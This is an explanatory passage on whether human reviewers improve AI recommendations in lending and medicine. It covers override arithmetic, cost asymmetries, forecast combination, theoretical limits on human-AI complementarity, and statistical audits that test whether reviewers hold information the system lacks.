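# Whether human review adds value to AI recommendations when reviewers see the same information

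## What it means for human review to add value

In human review of AI recommendations, an AI system proposes a decision, score or diagnosis for a case, and a person looks at the proposal and can change it before it takes effect. Banks do this with loans, hospitals with scans, and welfare agencies with benefit claims, and in many of these settings the law requires it. The usual rationale is that a person will catch some of the system's mistakes, but a reviewer who can correct a wrong answer can also overturn a right one. Whether review helps on balance depends on how often each happens, which depends a good deal on whether the reviewer knows anything about the case that the system does not.

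### A loan application, from input to decision

When someone applies for a personal loan, the lender's software gathers the application form (income, housing, job) and the credit bureau's file on past debts. It turns them into a score that estimates how likely the applicant is to repay, then checks the result against the lender's rules. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, describes four intended results in its examiners' handbook *Retail Lending* (2021): automatic approval, automatic refusal, a recommendation to approve, or a recommendation to refuse. Most unsecured loans get an automatic answer. The recommendations generally go to a bank employee for "manual underwriting", in which the employee works through the file and decides.

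That employee is the reviewer, and a decision that differs from the software's recommendation is an override. Lenders count two kinds of override. In a high-side override, the bank refuses an applicant whose score meets the cutoff, and in a low-side override, it approves an applicant whose score is below it.

Two underwriters with the same job can improve on a software recommendation in different ways. Suppose the first sees only the application, the credit file and the recommendation. This underwriter has the same information as the software, and can improve on the recommendation only by reading that information better. The second also makes a phone call and learns that the applicant starts a better-paid job on Monday. With this additional information, the second underwriter could make a better decision than the software despite being much worse at reading credit files.

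### Three comparisons

To find out whether its underwriters improve decisions, the bank needs a baseline for the reviewed decisions. Comparing them with the decisions underwriters make unaided shows whether the software helps the underwriters. Comparing them with the software's unreviewed recommendations shows whether the underwriters improve on those recommendations. To learn whether it should combine the two at all, the bank needs to compare the reviewed decisions with those of whichever does better alone.

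*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses "augmentation" for cases where a human with AI does better than the human alone, and "synergy" for cases where the combination does better than either one alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by the same team, points out that people who praise human-AI teams usually mean synergy, since otherwise they would just use the better of the two, yet many studies test only for augmentation. Of the 1,955 measured effects pooled in the 2026 paper, only 171 came from experiments that also scored the AI on its own. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. A vendor can therefore truthfully report that staff perform better with its software than without it, even if the staff are making the software's decisions worse.

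Human review that comes after an AI recommendation should be judged against the AI alone. The recommendation already exists when the underwriter opens the file, and the bank could let it take effect at no further cost. The underwriter's contribution to accuracy is therefore the accuracy of the final decisions minus the accuracy of the AI's recommendations. How well underwriters did before the software arrived is relevant to whether the bank should buy the software, but not to whether it should pay someone to check the recommendations.

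A review stage can be more accurate than the software alone but less accurate than unaided underwriters, in which case the bank would do better to switch the software off. The stricter test therefore compares review with either the software alone or the unaided underwriters, whichever is more accurate. *Does AI help humans make better decisions* (Ben-Michael and Greiner, 2024) shows how an organisation can estimate the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI from one study, in which people make every final decision but see the AI's recommendation only on a random selection of cases.

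### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose an AI system is right on 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and a person working without it is right on 820. The organisation has the person review the AI's recommendations. The reviewer accepts 920 of them and overrides 80. Of those 80 overrides, 30 correct an error and 50 spoil a right answer. The number of right decisions at the end is

900 + 30 − 50 = 880.

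That is 60 more right decisions than the person would make alone, so there is augmentation. There is no synergy, because the review stage results in 20 fewer right decisions than the AI would make alone.

If the reviewer corrects *c* errors and spoils *s* right answers, review changes the number of right decisions by *c* − *s*, so accuracy rises only if *c* is larger than *s*. In a yes-or-no decision, every override either corrects an error or spoils a right answer, because there is only one other answer. Overrides therefore raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right. In the example, 30 of the 80 overrides are right, or 37.5%.

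(With more than two possible answers, say a choice among several diagnoses, a reviewer can also swap one wrong answer for another, which changes nothing. Corrections must still outnumber spoiled answers, but they no longer need to make up half of all overrides.)

This rule doesn't include the number of overrides, the reviewer's unaided accuracy, or the AI's accuracy, but the AI's accuracy strongly affects how hard the rule is to satisfy. The AI in the example errs on one case in ten, so if the reviewer had chosen 80 cases to override at random, about 8 of the overrides would have been right. The reviewer got 30 right, almost four times as many. This reviewer can tell good recommendations from bad ones to some extent, but still does harm.

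Before the reviewer looks, the odds that a given recommendation is wrong are 1 to 9. For an overridden recommendation to be at least as likely wrong as right, the reviewer must override wrong recommendations at no less than nine times the rate of right ones. The reviewer overrode 30 of the 100 wrong recommendations (30%) and 50 of the 900 right ones (5.6%), a ratio of only 5.4. If the AI were right 99% of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 99. A reviewer whose skill stays the same therefore goes from useful to harmful as systems improve.

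Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, prove a matching result for people who form their own view before they see the AI's. Their condition, Human Correction, is that the algorithm is wrong in more than half of the cases where the final decision sides with the human against it. Human Correction is necessary and sufficient for synergy if the AI is more accurate than the human and the final decision never changes an answer they agreed on. People do sometimes abandon an answer they shared with the AI, and a more general theorem covers this by applying the same more-than-half requirement to all overrides together.

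They also tabulated seven sets of clinical results. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, then saw an AI's answer (a simulated AI in five of the seven), then gave a final decision. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Final decision | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding risk, colonoscopy video | 73% | 83% | 78% | 414 of 1,116 (37%) |
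| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 72 of 174 (41%) |
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 203 of 452 (45%) |
| Inflammatory lesions, capsule endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 339 of 699 (48%) |
| Ulcerative colitis activity | 83% | 80% | 84% | 546 of 906 (60%) |
| Spinal fractures, X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| Colorectal lesions, video | 77% | 73% | 80% | 1,199 of 1,623 (74%) |

The final decisions are more accurate than the AI's exactly when more than half the overrides are right, which is simple arithmetic. The finding is that this happened only in the tasks where the clinicians were stronger than the AI. In all four tasks where the AI was stronger, fewer than half the overrides were right, and the clinicians lowered accuracy below the AI's. In the three where the clinicians were stronger, the combination beat both the clinicians alone and the AI alone. Seven tasks are not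 many, and most of the AIs were stand-ins, but the odds give reason to expect this pattern.

In the knee MRI study, the radiologists' first reading differed from the AI's answer 507 times. They were only slightly more likely to keep their own reading when it was right (91%) than when it was wrong (84%). Since the AI was right in more than half of the disagreements, this difference was too small for their review to improve on the AI's answers.

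### When the two kinds of error cost different amounts

Accuracy counts all errors equally, but in lending some errors lose more money than others. A bank may lose the principal if it approves someone who then defaults, but it loses only the profit if it refuses someone who would have repaid.

Suppose the software recommends refusal, and the underwriter is thinking of approving. Let *p* be the chance that the refusal is wrong, meaning that the applicant would repay. With probability *p*, the override saves the cost of a wrong denial. With probability 1 − *p*, it incurs the cost of a wrong approval. The override pays on average if

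*p* × (cost of a wrong denial) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of a wrong approval),

which rearranges to

*p* / (1 − *p*) > (cost of a wrong approval) / (cost of a wrong denial).

With equal costs, the right-hand side is 1 and *p* must exceed one half, as in the break-even rule. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) discusses unequal costs published with a German credit dataset, in which approving a defaulter costs 5 and refusing a good payer costs 1. With those costs, *p* must exceed 5/6, so an underwriter who overturns refusals and is right four times out of five loses the bank money.

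By contrast, turning an approval into a refusal is worthwhile when the applicant's chance of default exceeds 1/6, so an underwriter can be wrong about most such overrides and still save the bank money. If all 80 overrides in the worked example turned approvals into refusals, the 30 right ones would save 150 and the 50 wrong ones would cost 50, a net gain of 100 even though the reviewer lowered accuracy. If all 80 turned refusals into approvals, the bank would gain 30 and lose 250. The override success rate is the same in both cases, which is a good reason to tally high-side and low-side overrides separately.

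Elkan warns that it is easy to measure different costs against different baselines, for instance by counting a lost profit as if it were money paid out. For the rule above, each cost should be the difference between what the right decision and the wrong decision would have brought in on the same applicant. The reviewer's time is also a cost, so a review stage whose overrides only break even loses money overall.

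### Meehl and the broken leg

The underlying question is older than AI. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether clinicians predict better by weighing a patient's data in their heads or by putting the data into a formula. About 20 studies had made the comparison by then, and the formula did at least as well as the clinician in every one, though many of the formulas were far from the best available. In his 1996 preface, excerpted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl cites a later tally of 136 studies, no more than 5% of which favoured the clinician.

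These studies mostly compare the person with the formula. They provide evidence about which performs better alone, and so about the performance the two together usually have to beat to show synergy. They don't establish whether a clinician who has seen the formula's answer can improve on it.

Meehl described a case in which a person can clearly improve on a formula. The formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone has just learned that the professor broke a leg. The formula doesn't account for this decisive fact, so the chance that its prediction is wrong is close to 1, far above any plausible break-even point for overriding it. Similarly, a program that estimates the risk of an operation may assume that the surgeon can give a blood transfusion, while the physician knows that this patient is a Jehovah's Witness and will refuse one.

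Reviewers sometimes know a decisive fact that the algorithm lacks, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. But if they can override the algorithm in those cases, they can also override it when they only imagine they have such a fact. In formalising Meehl's idea, Campagner and colleagues require only that the human be right and the algorithm wrong in some cases, which is a much weaker condition than knowing such a fact. The knee MRI study had 223 such readings, but the final decisions were still less accurate than the AI's because nothing distinguished those readings from the 284 in which the radiologist was wrong and the AI right.

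### Reasons for review other than accuracy

An organisation might accept the loss of 20 right decisions per 1,000 in the worked example and keep its reviewers. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine roles that lawmakers may want a person to play in an automated decision. Correcting errors is one. Others include giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the people affected, carrying responsibility, taking over in an emergency, slowing things down, and preserving jobs. They observe that policymakers rarely say which role they want, and that nobody can judge whether a person is filling a role without knowing what it is. Four of these reasons for keeping a person involved come up often, and an accuracy figure measures none of them.

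Human review can make lending more or less fair. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process* notes that lenders can use overrides to widen access to credit, but that overriding for some applicants and not for similar ones may amount to unlawful discrimination. A bank therefore has to compare how its reviewers treat applicants with similar files across legally protected groups. It could find unequal treatment even if nine out of ten overrides were right.

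Accountability means that someone answers for the decision. Crootof and colleagues accept this as a legitimate role for a reviewer who has the power, information, judgment and time to decide. They contrast this reviewer with a "liability sponge", M. C. Elish and Tim Hwang's term for a person who takes the blame for an outcome they could not have changed. Evaluating this role means checking the reviewer's authority, access to the file and minutes per case.

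A right to be heard means that the person affected by a decision can put their side to someone able to act on it, and receives reasons that answer what they said. This can also improve accuracy, since an applicant who explains that they have a new job gives the reviewer the kind of fact the software lacked.

Acceptance depends on what people think of the process. Crootof and colleagues cite work by Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman, who found that people saw decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. Surveys can measure acceptance, but a good result isn't evidence that the decisions are good, because a reviewer who approves everything may still reassure people.

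## When the same information can support a better decision

If lending software already uses the information in an applicant's file as well as anyone could, even the most skilled underwriter with the same information adds nothing by reviewing it. The proof depends on a few conditions, each of which may fail in practice.

### Why a second reading can add nothing

Suppose 100 loan applicants have identical files and 90 of them will repay. Nothing in the files separates the 90 from the 10, so the best prediction for each applicant is a 90% chance of repayment. If rejecting someone who would repay is as bad as approving someone who won't, the best decision is to approve all 100, and the software recommends this.

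An underwriter reads the files and wants to refuse 20 of the applicants. The files are identical, so nothing in them distinguishes these 20 from the rest. If the underwriter knows nothing else about the applicants, the choice comes down to chance, such as a bad mood or a run of strong applications just before. These influences are unrelated to who repays, so about 18 of the 20 would have repaid, the same 90% as in the whole group. Refusing all 20 would correct about 2 errors and reverse about 18 correct recommendations.

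The same reasoning works for every other set of identical files, whatever share of the applicants repay. Write *x* for the system's inputs, *h* for the reviewer's judgment and *y* for the outcome. If *h* depends only on *x* and on chance unrelated to *y*, then

P(*y* | *x*, *h*) = P(*y* | *x*).

For someone who has the inputs, learning the reviewer's judgment doesn't change the probability of any outcome. The best decision depends only on those probabilities and on how bad each error would be, so the judgment doesn't change it either. If a system already makes the best decision, review can't improve on it, and every override makes the result worse on average unless the two options were equally good.

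The result applies to a committee of experts as much as to a trainee, and it does not require the software to be very accurate. In the example, the software is wrong about 10 applicants in 100. Everyone may know this, but nobody with only the file can tell which 10.

### When the system reads its inputs badly

Lending software doesn't always make the best possible prediction from its inputs. Software trained on salaried applicants may treat six months without pay as a sign of trouble, even when the form lists the applicant's job as ski instructor. The underwriter has the same file but knows how seasonal work pays. A person with the same information has the best chance of helping in cases like this, which are unlike those in the software's training data.

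Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, offer a way to find such cases. Real files are rarely identical, so they look for cases that algorithms can't tell apart. They first fix a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. A group of cases is "indistinguishable" to that class if, within the group, no model's predictions track the outcome more than negligibly (formally, the covariance is at most a small number α). If a person's predictions do track the outcome within the group, the person is contributing something that no model in the class can.

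They prove that a straight-line formula predicting the outcome from the person's judgment then has a lower squared error, within each group, than any model in the class. The gap is at least four times the squared covariance between judgment and outcome, minus 2α. This assumes that an analyst can find the groups, has past judgments and outcomes to fit the formula, and is predicting something that the prediction doesn't change. The formula also makes the final prediction, whereas in ordinary review the person decides.

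In their main test, three radiologists and eight leading algorithms had the same information. Each read 500 chest X-rays for atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung, and the radiologists saw only the images. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well. But all eight algorithms reported atelectasis in 148 of the patients (29.6%), and the radiologists correctly concluded that some of these patients didn't have it.

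The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition and 42 did not. The first radiologist would have corrected 18 false alarms but missed 17 real cases, a net gain of one right answer. The second would have corrected 20 and missed 29, and the third would have corrected 8 and missed 7. Alur and colleagues report a clear advantage for the radiologists because they use a correlation-like score that gives zero to anyone who always gives the same answer, however often it is right. The radiologists' readings did carry information: when the first one said "yes", 79% of the patients had the condition, compared with 49% when the same radiologist said "no". But 49% is so close to even that, if false alarms and missed cases are equally harmful, overriding the algorithms brings almost no benefit.

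The reference standard also favoured the radiologists. It was the majority vote of five other radiologists, so any reading habit the profession shares would count as correct. The 148 patients were "indistinguishable" only to the models in the chosen class, and a better algorithm might separate them without human help.

### When detail gets lost

A system may have the right inputs but leave useful detail out of its recommendation. If a lender's cutoff is 620, applicants who score 619 and 480 both come out as "refuse", but an underwriter with the file can see that they are very different and might improve on the recommendation with no additional information. However, the software already had both scores, so showing them would be cheaper than paying someone to work out the difference again.

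Detail can also be lost before the system makes its prediction. In another test by Alur and colleagues, people looked at photos of groups who had tried an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The algorithms used 33 features extracted from each photo, such as the number of people and their ages. A model built on those features was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of human guessers. At each level of the model's score, the human guesses still helped to predict who had succeeded. The people did have more information than the model, because the photo contains more than the 33 features, but whoever runs the system also has the photo and could give it to a model that reads images.

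### When the reviewer knows more or wants something else

The proof fails at a different step when the underwriter phones the applicants. The files still don't explain why the underwriter refuses 20 of the 100 applicants with identical files, but the phone calls do, and the 20 may now include most of the 10 who would default. Statistical tests for additional information look for this pattern in past decisions.

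The proof also assumes that the system and the organisation have the same objective. If the software counts all errors equally but a default costs the bank five times as much as a wrong refusal, it will approve applicants with a 20% risk of default, even though the bank does better to refuse anyone whose risk is above about 17%. An underwriter who refuses these applicants improves the decision without knowing anything new about them, although the bank could get the same gain by changing the software's cutoff.

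Sometimes the reviewer's objective differs from the organisation's, as it might for a loan officer on commission. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, models an organisation that can either act on an algorithm's prediction or hand the decision to someone with private information and possibly different aims. Handing it over is best only if the organisation would have made the same choice had it seen that person's information. Otherwise, requiring a human in the loop can produce worse decisions than having no human. A more informative algorithm doesn't necessarily solve this, and in Xu's model it can be better to withhold some information.

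### Mixing two estimates

When the AI and the reviewer both produce a number, such as the value of a house, an organisation can mix the two instead of choosing between them. Suppose both are right on average, and their errors have standard deviations *s_a* for the AI and *s_h* for the human, the AI's being smaller. Let *r* be the error correlation. It is 1 if the two err in lockstep, 0 if their errors are unrelated, and negative if one tends to be too high when the other is too low. A mix that gives the human weight *w* and the AI weight 1 − *w* has an error variance of

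(1 − *w*)² *s_a*² + *w*² *s_h*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*) *r s_a s_h*.

With *w* = 0 this is the AI's own variance. Moving *w* slightly above 0 takes away about 2*w s_a*² and adds about 2*w r s_a s_h*, so it helps only if *r s_a s_h* is smaller than *s_a*². The human therefore deserves some positive weight only if

*r* < *s_a* / *s_h*,

and the best weight is

*w* = (*s_a*² − *r s_a s_h*) / (*s_a*² + *s_h*² − 2*r s_a s_h*).

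Bates and Granger published this approach in 1969, and *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) gives the formula for any number of forecasts. The table applies the formula to *s_a* = 1 and *s_h* = 1.5, so the error variance is 1 for the AI alone and 2.25 for the human alone.

| Error correlation | Best weight on the human | Error variance of the best mix | Error variance of a plain average |
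|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 23% | 0.87 | 1.04 |
| 0.6 | 7% | 0.99 | 1.26 |
| 0.67 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.31 |

When the human's and the AI's errors have a correlation of 0.3, the best mix of their estimates reduces the AI's error variance by about 13%. At 0.6 the reduction is less than 1%, and at 0.67 (*s_a*/*s_h*) the best mix gives the human's estimate no weight. The same is true when a reviewer has the same inputs as an AI whose estimate is the best possible from them. The reviewer's error is then the AI's error plus an extra error uncorrelated with it, which makes the correlation exactly *s_a*/*s_h*.

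A reviewer who overrides the system outright doesn't combine the two estimates in the best proportion. Suppose the software values a house at $300,000, a surveyor values it at $340,000, and the lender needs it to be worth $320,000. With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, the best weighted average is about $309,000, so the lender should refuse. A surveyor with the power to override would put down $340,000, giving the human estimate a weight of 100% instead of 23%. Unless the surveyor can pick out the houses on which the software is unusually inaccurate, replacing its valuations raises the error variance from 1 to 2.25. Overriding outright suits cases like Meehl's broken leg, where one fact makes the system's prediction worthless, but not ordinary differences of opinion.

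The formula requires knowing the size of the errors and their correlation. In practice people have to estimate both, and Wang and colleagues note that simple averages often beat theoretically optimal weights. They also warn that combining forecasts is unlikely to help when they use the same or heavily overlapping information.

### What the reviewer is worth on top of the system

The same question can be framed for any kind of decision as one about the marginal value of information. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the value of a signal as how much an ideal decision-maker could reduce expected losses by using it. The marginal value of the AI to an expert is the value of the AI's signal and the expert's knowledge together, minus the value of the expert's knowledge alone. The marginal value of human review is the same combined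 value minus the value of the AI's signal alone. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, propose measuring what human decisions add to AI predictions in this way.

A signal that is useless alone can add a lot of value to another signal. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them assesses a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%, perhaps too low to justify treatment. If both assess the patient and flag the disease, the chance is 83%. The 83% figure assumes that their errors are independent, for instance because the doctor examines the patient while the AI reads laboratory results. If both read the same X-ray, the second flag adds much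 less.

This is also why a more accurate AI can be less useful to a given expert. In their model, the expert and the AI each average several equally useful, independent clues. Suppose an underwriter has ten clues from the application file. A transactions model uses five clues, four of them from bank records the underwriter never sees. A file model uses ten, nine of which the underwriter already has. The table shows expected squared errors calculated from their formulas, assuming each clue is a tenth as informative as what everyone knows at the start.

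| | Transactions model | File model |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Underwriter alone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both, combined perfectly | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Both, if the underwriter double-counts | 0.43 | 0.53 |

The file model is more accurate by itself, but it can cut the underwriter's error by less than 3%, compared with 14% for the transactions model. The underwriter in turn adds almost nothing to the file model. The cause is the overlap in what they know, not the file model's accuracy. Amin and colleagues prove that a more accurate AI is always more useful to an expert who combines the signals perfectly, as long as the share of the AI's clues that the expert already has stays fixed. The AI becomes less useful when it improves by learning what the expert already knew.

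The last row of the table shows the results when the underwriter treats the AI's answer as independent evidence. If an underwriter and a file model both respond to the same missed payment, they will tend to agree, and the underwriter may mistake that agreement for confirmation. This hardly matters with the transactions model, but with the file model the combination is worse than either the AI or the underwriter alone. More generally, the gain from review is the reviewer's marginal value minus the loss from using the signals badly. A reviewer with the same information as an ideal system has zero marginal value, so review can't improve the decision and any misuse of the signals makes it worse.

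### When nobody knows how good the AI is

Finding the best mix of human and AI judgment requires a track record, which a new model may not have. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study a person who knows their own accuracy and can see how the AI's answers compare with their own, but doesn't know how closely the AI's answers follow the truth. They ask when such a person can be certain of doing better with the AI than without it.

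A person can always use an AI's answers to improve their own judgment if the answers follow the truth to at least some minimum degree and the AI's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the person's. The person finds the part of the AI's answer that they couldn't have predicted from their own judgment, then adjusts slightly in that direction. If the errors are positively correlated, improvement is guaranteed only if the AI's minimum quality and the person's own noise are large enough to outweigh the shared error. Someone who knows the full pattern of errors doesn't need these conditions, because they can benefit from any information that isn't redundant.

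The theory guarantees only augmentation. It does not show that the person improves on the AI.

Byun and Wilder measured the correlation between human and AI errors in two sets of forecasts, using GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, OpenAI models from 2025. The correlation was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events with 7,383 human forecasts. Part of this may come from the questions themselves, since two forecasters who both give an unpredictable event a 50% chance will make the same error whatever happens. The correlation was 0.216 on predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments.

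They then tried prompts intended to make the AI's errors differ from people's. Only 1 of the 12 combinations of prompt and task, asking for contrarian reasoning on the survey experiments, produced a negative correlation. That prompt raised the mean squared error of the AI's own predictions from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but slightly lowered the error of the combined human and AI predictions, from 0.0051 to 0.0049. The best predictions from the human forecasts alone had an error of 0.0052. In this case, the less accurate AI was slightly more useful to people, as the theory allows.

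### Why knowing each one's confidence is not enough

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that it isn't safe to follow whichever of the AI and the reviewer is more confident, or to use any similar rule. This holds even if both are perfectly calibrated, meaning that 70% of the cases to which each gives a 70% chance turn out positive. Here is a small example with 15 loan applicants, where an estimate above 50% means "approve".

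| Applicants | AI's estimate of repayment | Underwriter's estimate | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 70% | 70% | All repay |
| 3 | 70% | 40% | All default |
| 3 | 40% | 70% | All default |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | All repay |

Both are calibrated. Each gives 10 applicants a 70% chance of repaying, of whom 7 repay, and gives the other 5 a 40% chance, of whom 2 repay. Each alone is right about 10 of the 15. Following whichever is more confident means approving all six applicants on whom they disagree. All six default, so this method is right about only 7 of the 15. Averaging the two estimates gives the same result.

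The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns the stated probabilities into a yes or a no. If a rule sometimes follows one party and sometimes the other, there is some set of cases on which it does worse than both. The proof builds such a set much as the table does, by finding combinations of estimates where the rule's answer differs from one party's and making that party right in those cases. The only rules that never do worse than the weaker party are those that always follow the same party, except when the other is completely certain. Being 95% sure is not enough, because a reviewer who is "95% sure" may be right much less often than that when the AI disagrees.

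Peng and colleagues assume that nobody has data on how the two sets of estimates and the outcomes go together. Anyone who had seen the table would refuse the applicant whenever the AI and the underwriter disagree, and would be right about at least 13 of the 15 applicants. The theorem is therefore a reason to collect that data and doesn't prove that review must fail. Campagner and colleagues add that a person who looks at the particular case isn't applying a fixed rule to two numbers. This is true, so the theorem doesn't rule out useful review by such a person, but the reviewer still needs some way to tell when to overrule the AI. The exception for certainty suggests a modest role for reviewers, in which they let the system decide and step in only for obvious mistakes.

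### Designing recommendations for a reviewer who knows more

If the reviewer does have private information, the most accurate recommendation may not be the most useful one. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, note that a recommendation matters only when it changes the reviewer's decision. They assume that a recommendation never pushes a reviewer in the opposite direction, so in each case the reviewer either follows it or ignores it. A designer should then choose the recommendation that is best for the cases where it would change the reviewer's decision, since its accuracy doesn't matter on cases the reviewer will get right anyway.

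They tested this in an online hiring game with 1,083 participants, who each decided whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants. Participants saw only the job an applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. Every engineering applicant was good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. For each personality type, a "predictive" algorithm gave the advice that was best across all applicants of that type. A "complementary" algorithm gave the advice that was best across the non-engineers, because participants could be expected to hire the engineers anyway. The algorithms' advice differed for only one of the five personality types.

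Participants made the right decision 69.5% of the time without advice, 76.2% with the predictive algorithm and 81.6% with the complementary one. The best possible algorithm acting alone would have scored 76%. People with complementary advice therefore did better than either people or algorithms alone, while predictive advice only brought people up to the algorithm's level. This happened even though the complementary algorithm can't be more accurate than the predictive one when used alone. The result was easier to achieve in this game than it would be in real hiring, because participants could see exactly how job and personality determined who was good, and the designers knew in advance what participants knew. A lender would have to estimate what its underwriters know and when they follow advice.

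Reviewers also have to gather much of their additional information, by making a call or ordering a test, and a recommendation can affect whether they do. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, analyse a fully rational person who receives AI advice and then decides how much costly further information to gather. They compare the quality of the person's final decisions with and without the advice, leaving aside the cost of the search. If there are only two possible states of the world, such as repayment and default, advice can't make decisions worse on average.

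When there are three possible states, advice can lead to worse decisions. In one example, a treatment greatly helps patients with a severe condition, slightly helps low-risk patients, and harms a third group. Without advice, the doctor considers tests worth running. Advice can make the doctor sure enough to skip them, even though the tests would have led to better decisions. With four or more possible diagnoses and unequal stakes, advice can also shift the doctor's attention from the most important distinction to a less important one.

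## Testing past decisions for information the system lacks

An organisation can often use its own records to find out whether its reviewers have useful information that the system lacks. It first lists the information about a case that is available to the reviewers and to the system. It then checks whether past human decisions predicted outcomes better than is possible from the system's inputs alone.

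### An inventory of who knows what

The list covers what the system receives, what the reviewer sees, and what the reviewer could find out by interviewing someone, examining them or asking for new documents. For each fact that only the reviewer has, the list should also note whether the organisation could give that fact to the system instead. Part of a lender's list might look like this.

| Fact about the applicant | Software | Underwriter | Could the software have it? |
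|---|---|---|---|
| Income, housing and job | Yes | Yes | Already does |
| Past debts | Yes | Yes | Already does |
| Written explanation of a missed payment | No | In the file | Yes, with a model that reads text |
| Recent bank statements | No | On request | Yes, if the lender requests them from everyone |
| Better-paid job starting on Monday | No | By phone | Yes, if the form asks about it |
| Whether the applicant's answers hold up under questioning | No | By phone | Not easily |

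The written explanation, the bank statements and the new job are all useful, but they don't by themselves justify letting an underwriter decide. Someone may need to make a phone call and type in the answer, but the software can then use it. Software can even use loose notes. In their work on cases that algorithms can't tell apart, Alur and colleagues extend their result from a doctor's numerical judgment to free-text notes, which a second model turns into a prediction. The last row is a better reason to have a human decide.

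*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* argues that adding inputs can make a risk score worse when the recorded outcome is a biased stand-in for the real one, contrary to the common view that extra data can only improve a score or leave it unchanged. If a benefits agency mostly investigates claims in one district, adding the district to its fraud model will help predict recorded fraud, but may make the model worse at predicting actual fraud.

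Reviewers' notes are a good source for the inventory because they often contain facts that nobody designing a form would think to ask about. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied the notes of advisers at Georgia State University, who used software that flagged students at risk of failing. One student had a medical condition that ruled out long walks, so the adviser planned a timetable with classrooms close together.

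The inventory lists only what reviewers could know. They may never ask for this information, they may misjudge it, or it may be irrelevant to the outcome.

### Swapping judgments between matching cases

If an underwriter has only the software's inputs *x*, the underwriter's judgment *h* adds nothing to them: P(*y* | *x*, *h*) = P(*y* | *x*). Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, provide a way to look for evidence against this equation in past decisions:

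1. Take past cases with known inputs, human judgments and outcomes. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the human's errors across all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two judgments, so that each case gets the one made about its partner. Count the errors again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, say 1,000. The p-value is roughly the share of these shuffled versions that have as few errors as the real record, or fewer.

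If two applicants have identical files and the reviewer knows nothing else about them, only chance determines which one is approved and which is refused. The reviewer's actual decisions should then do no better than decisions shuffled between applicants with identical files. If they do much better, the reviewer was probably using information outside the file.

Suppose a lender grants every loan for a few months, whatever its underwriter advises, to learn who repays. It finds 40 pairs of applicants with identical files.

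| Pairs | Underwriter's two judgments | What the two applicants did | Effect of a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | The same | Anything | None |
| 6 | Different | The same | None |
| 9 | Different | Different, as the underwriter expected | 2 more errors |
| 1 | Different | Different, the reverse of what the underwriter expected | 2 fewer errors |

Only the last ten pairs affect the result. In each, the underwriter favoured one of two identical applicants, and one repaid while the other defaulted. An underwriter with no additional information would have an even chance of favouring the one who repaid, and so a chance of 11/1,024, or about 1.1%, of getting at least nine of the ten right. (Alur and colleagues settle ties at random, which lowers the p-value to about 0.6%.) The lender can be fairly confident that the underwriter knows something that isn't in the file.

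The lender can also pair applicants by the software's score instead of by their full files, but this is a weaker test. A positive result would show that the underwriter adds something to this particular score, though the underwriter might only be reading the same file better than the software does. Pairing by full files rules out that explanation.

Real files seldom match exactly, and loose matching can produce false positives. If one applicant in a pair earns slightly more, the underwriter may have favoured that applicant because of the income, which the software can see too. Alur and colleagues prove that, with *L* pairs, loose matching adds at most 1 − (1 − ε)^*L* to the false-positive rate, where ε is the largest amount by which any pair's true chance of a swap differs from one half. Even if ε is only 0.001, 100 pairs could add almost 10 percentage points. Using more pairs makes the test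 more sensitive but forces the analyst to accept worse matches. Alur and colleagues recommend other methods for images and other inputs with thousands of dimensions.

A positive result can also have a trivial cause. In a recession, underwriters may become stricter while defaults rise. If the software's inputs don't include the date, refusals will predict defaults among applicants with identical files, even if the underwriters know nothing about individual applicants beyond those files. Pairing only applicants from the same month would prevent this, and the date could be added to the software's inputs anyway.

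### Emergency patients with internal bleeding

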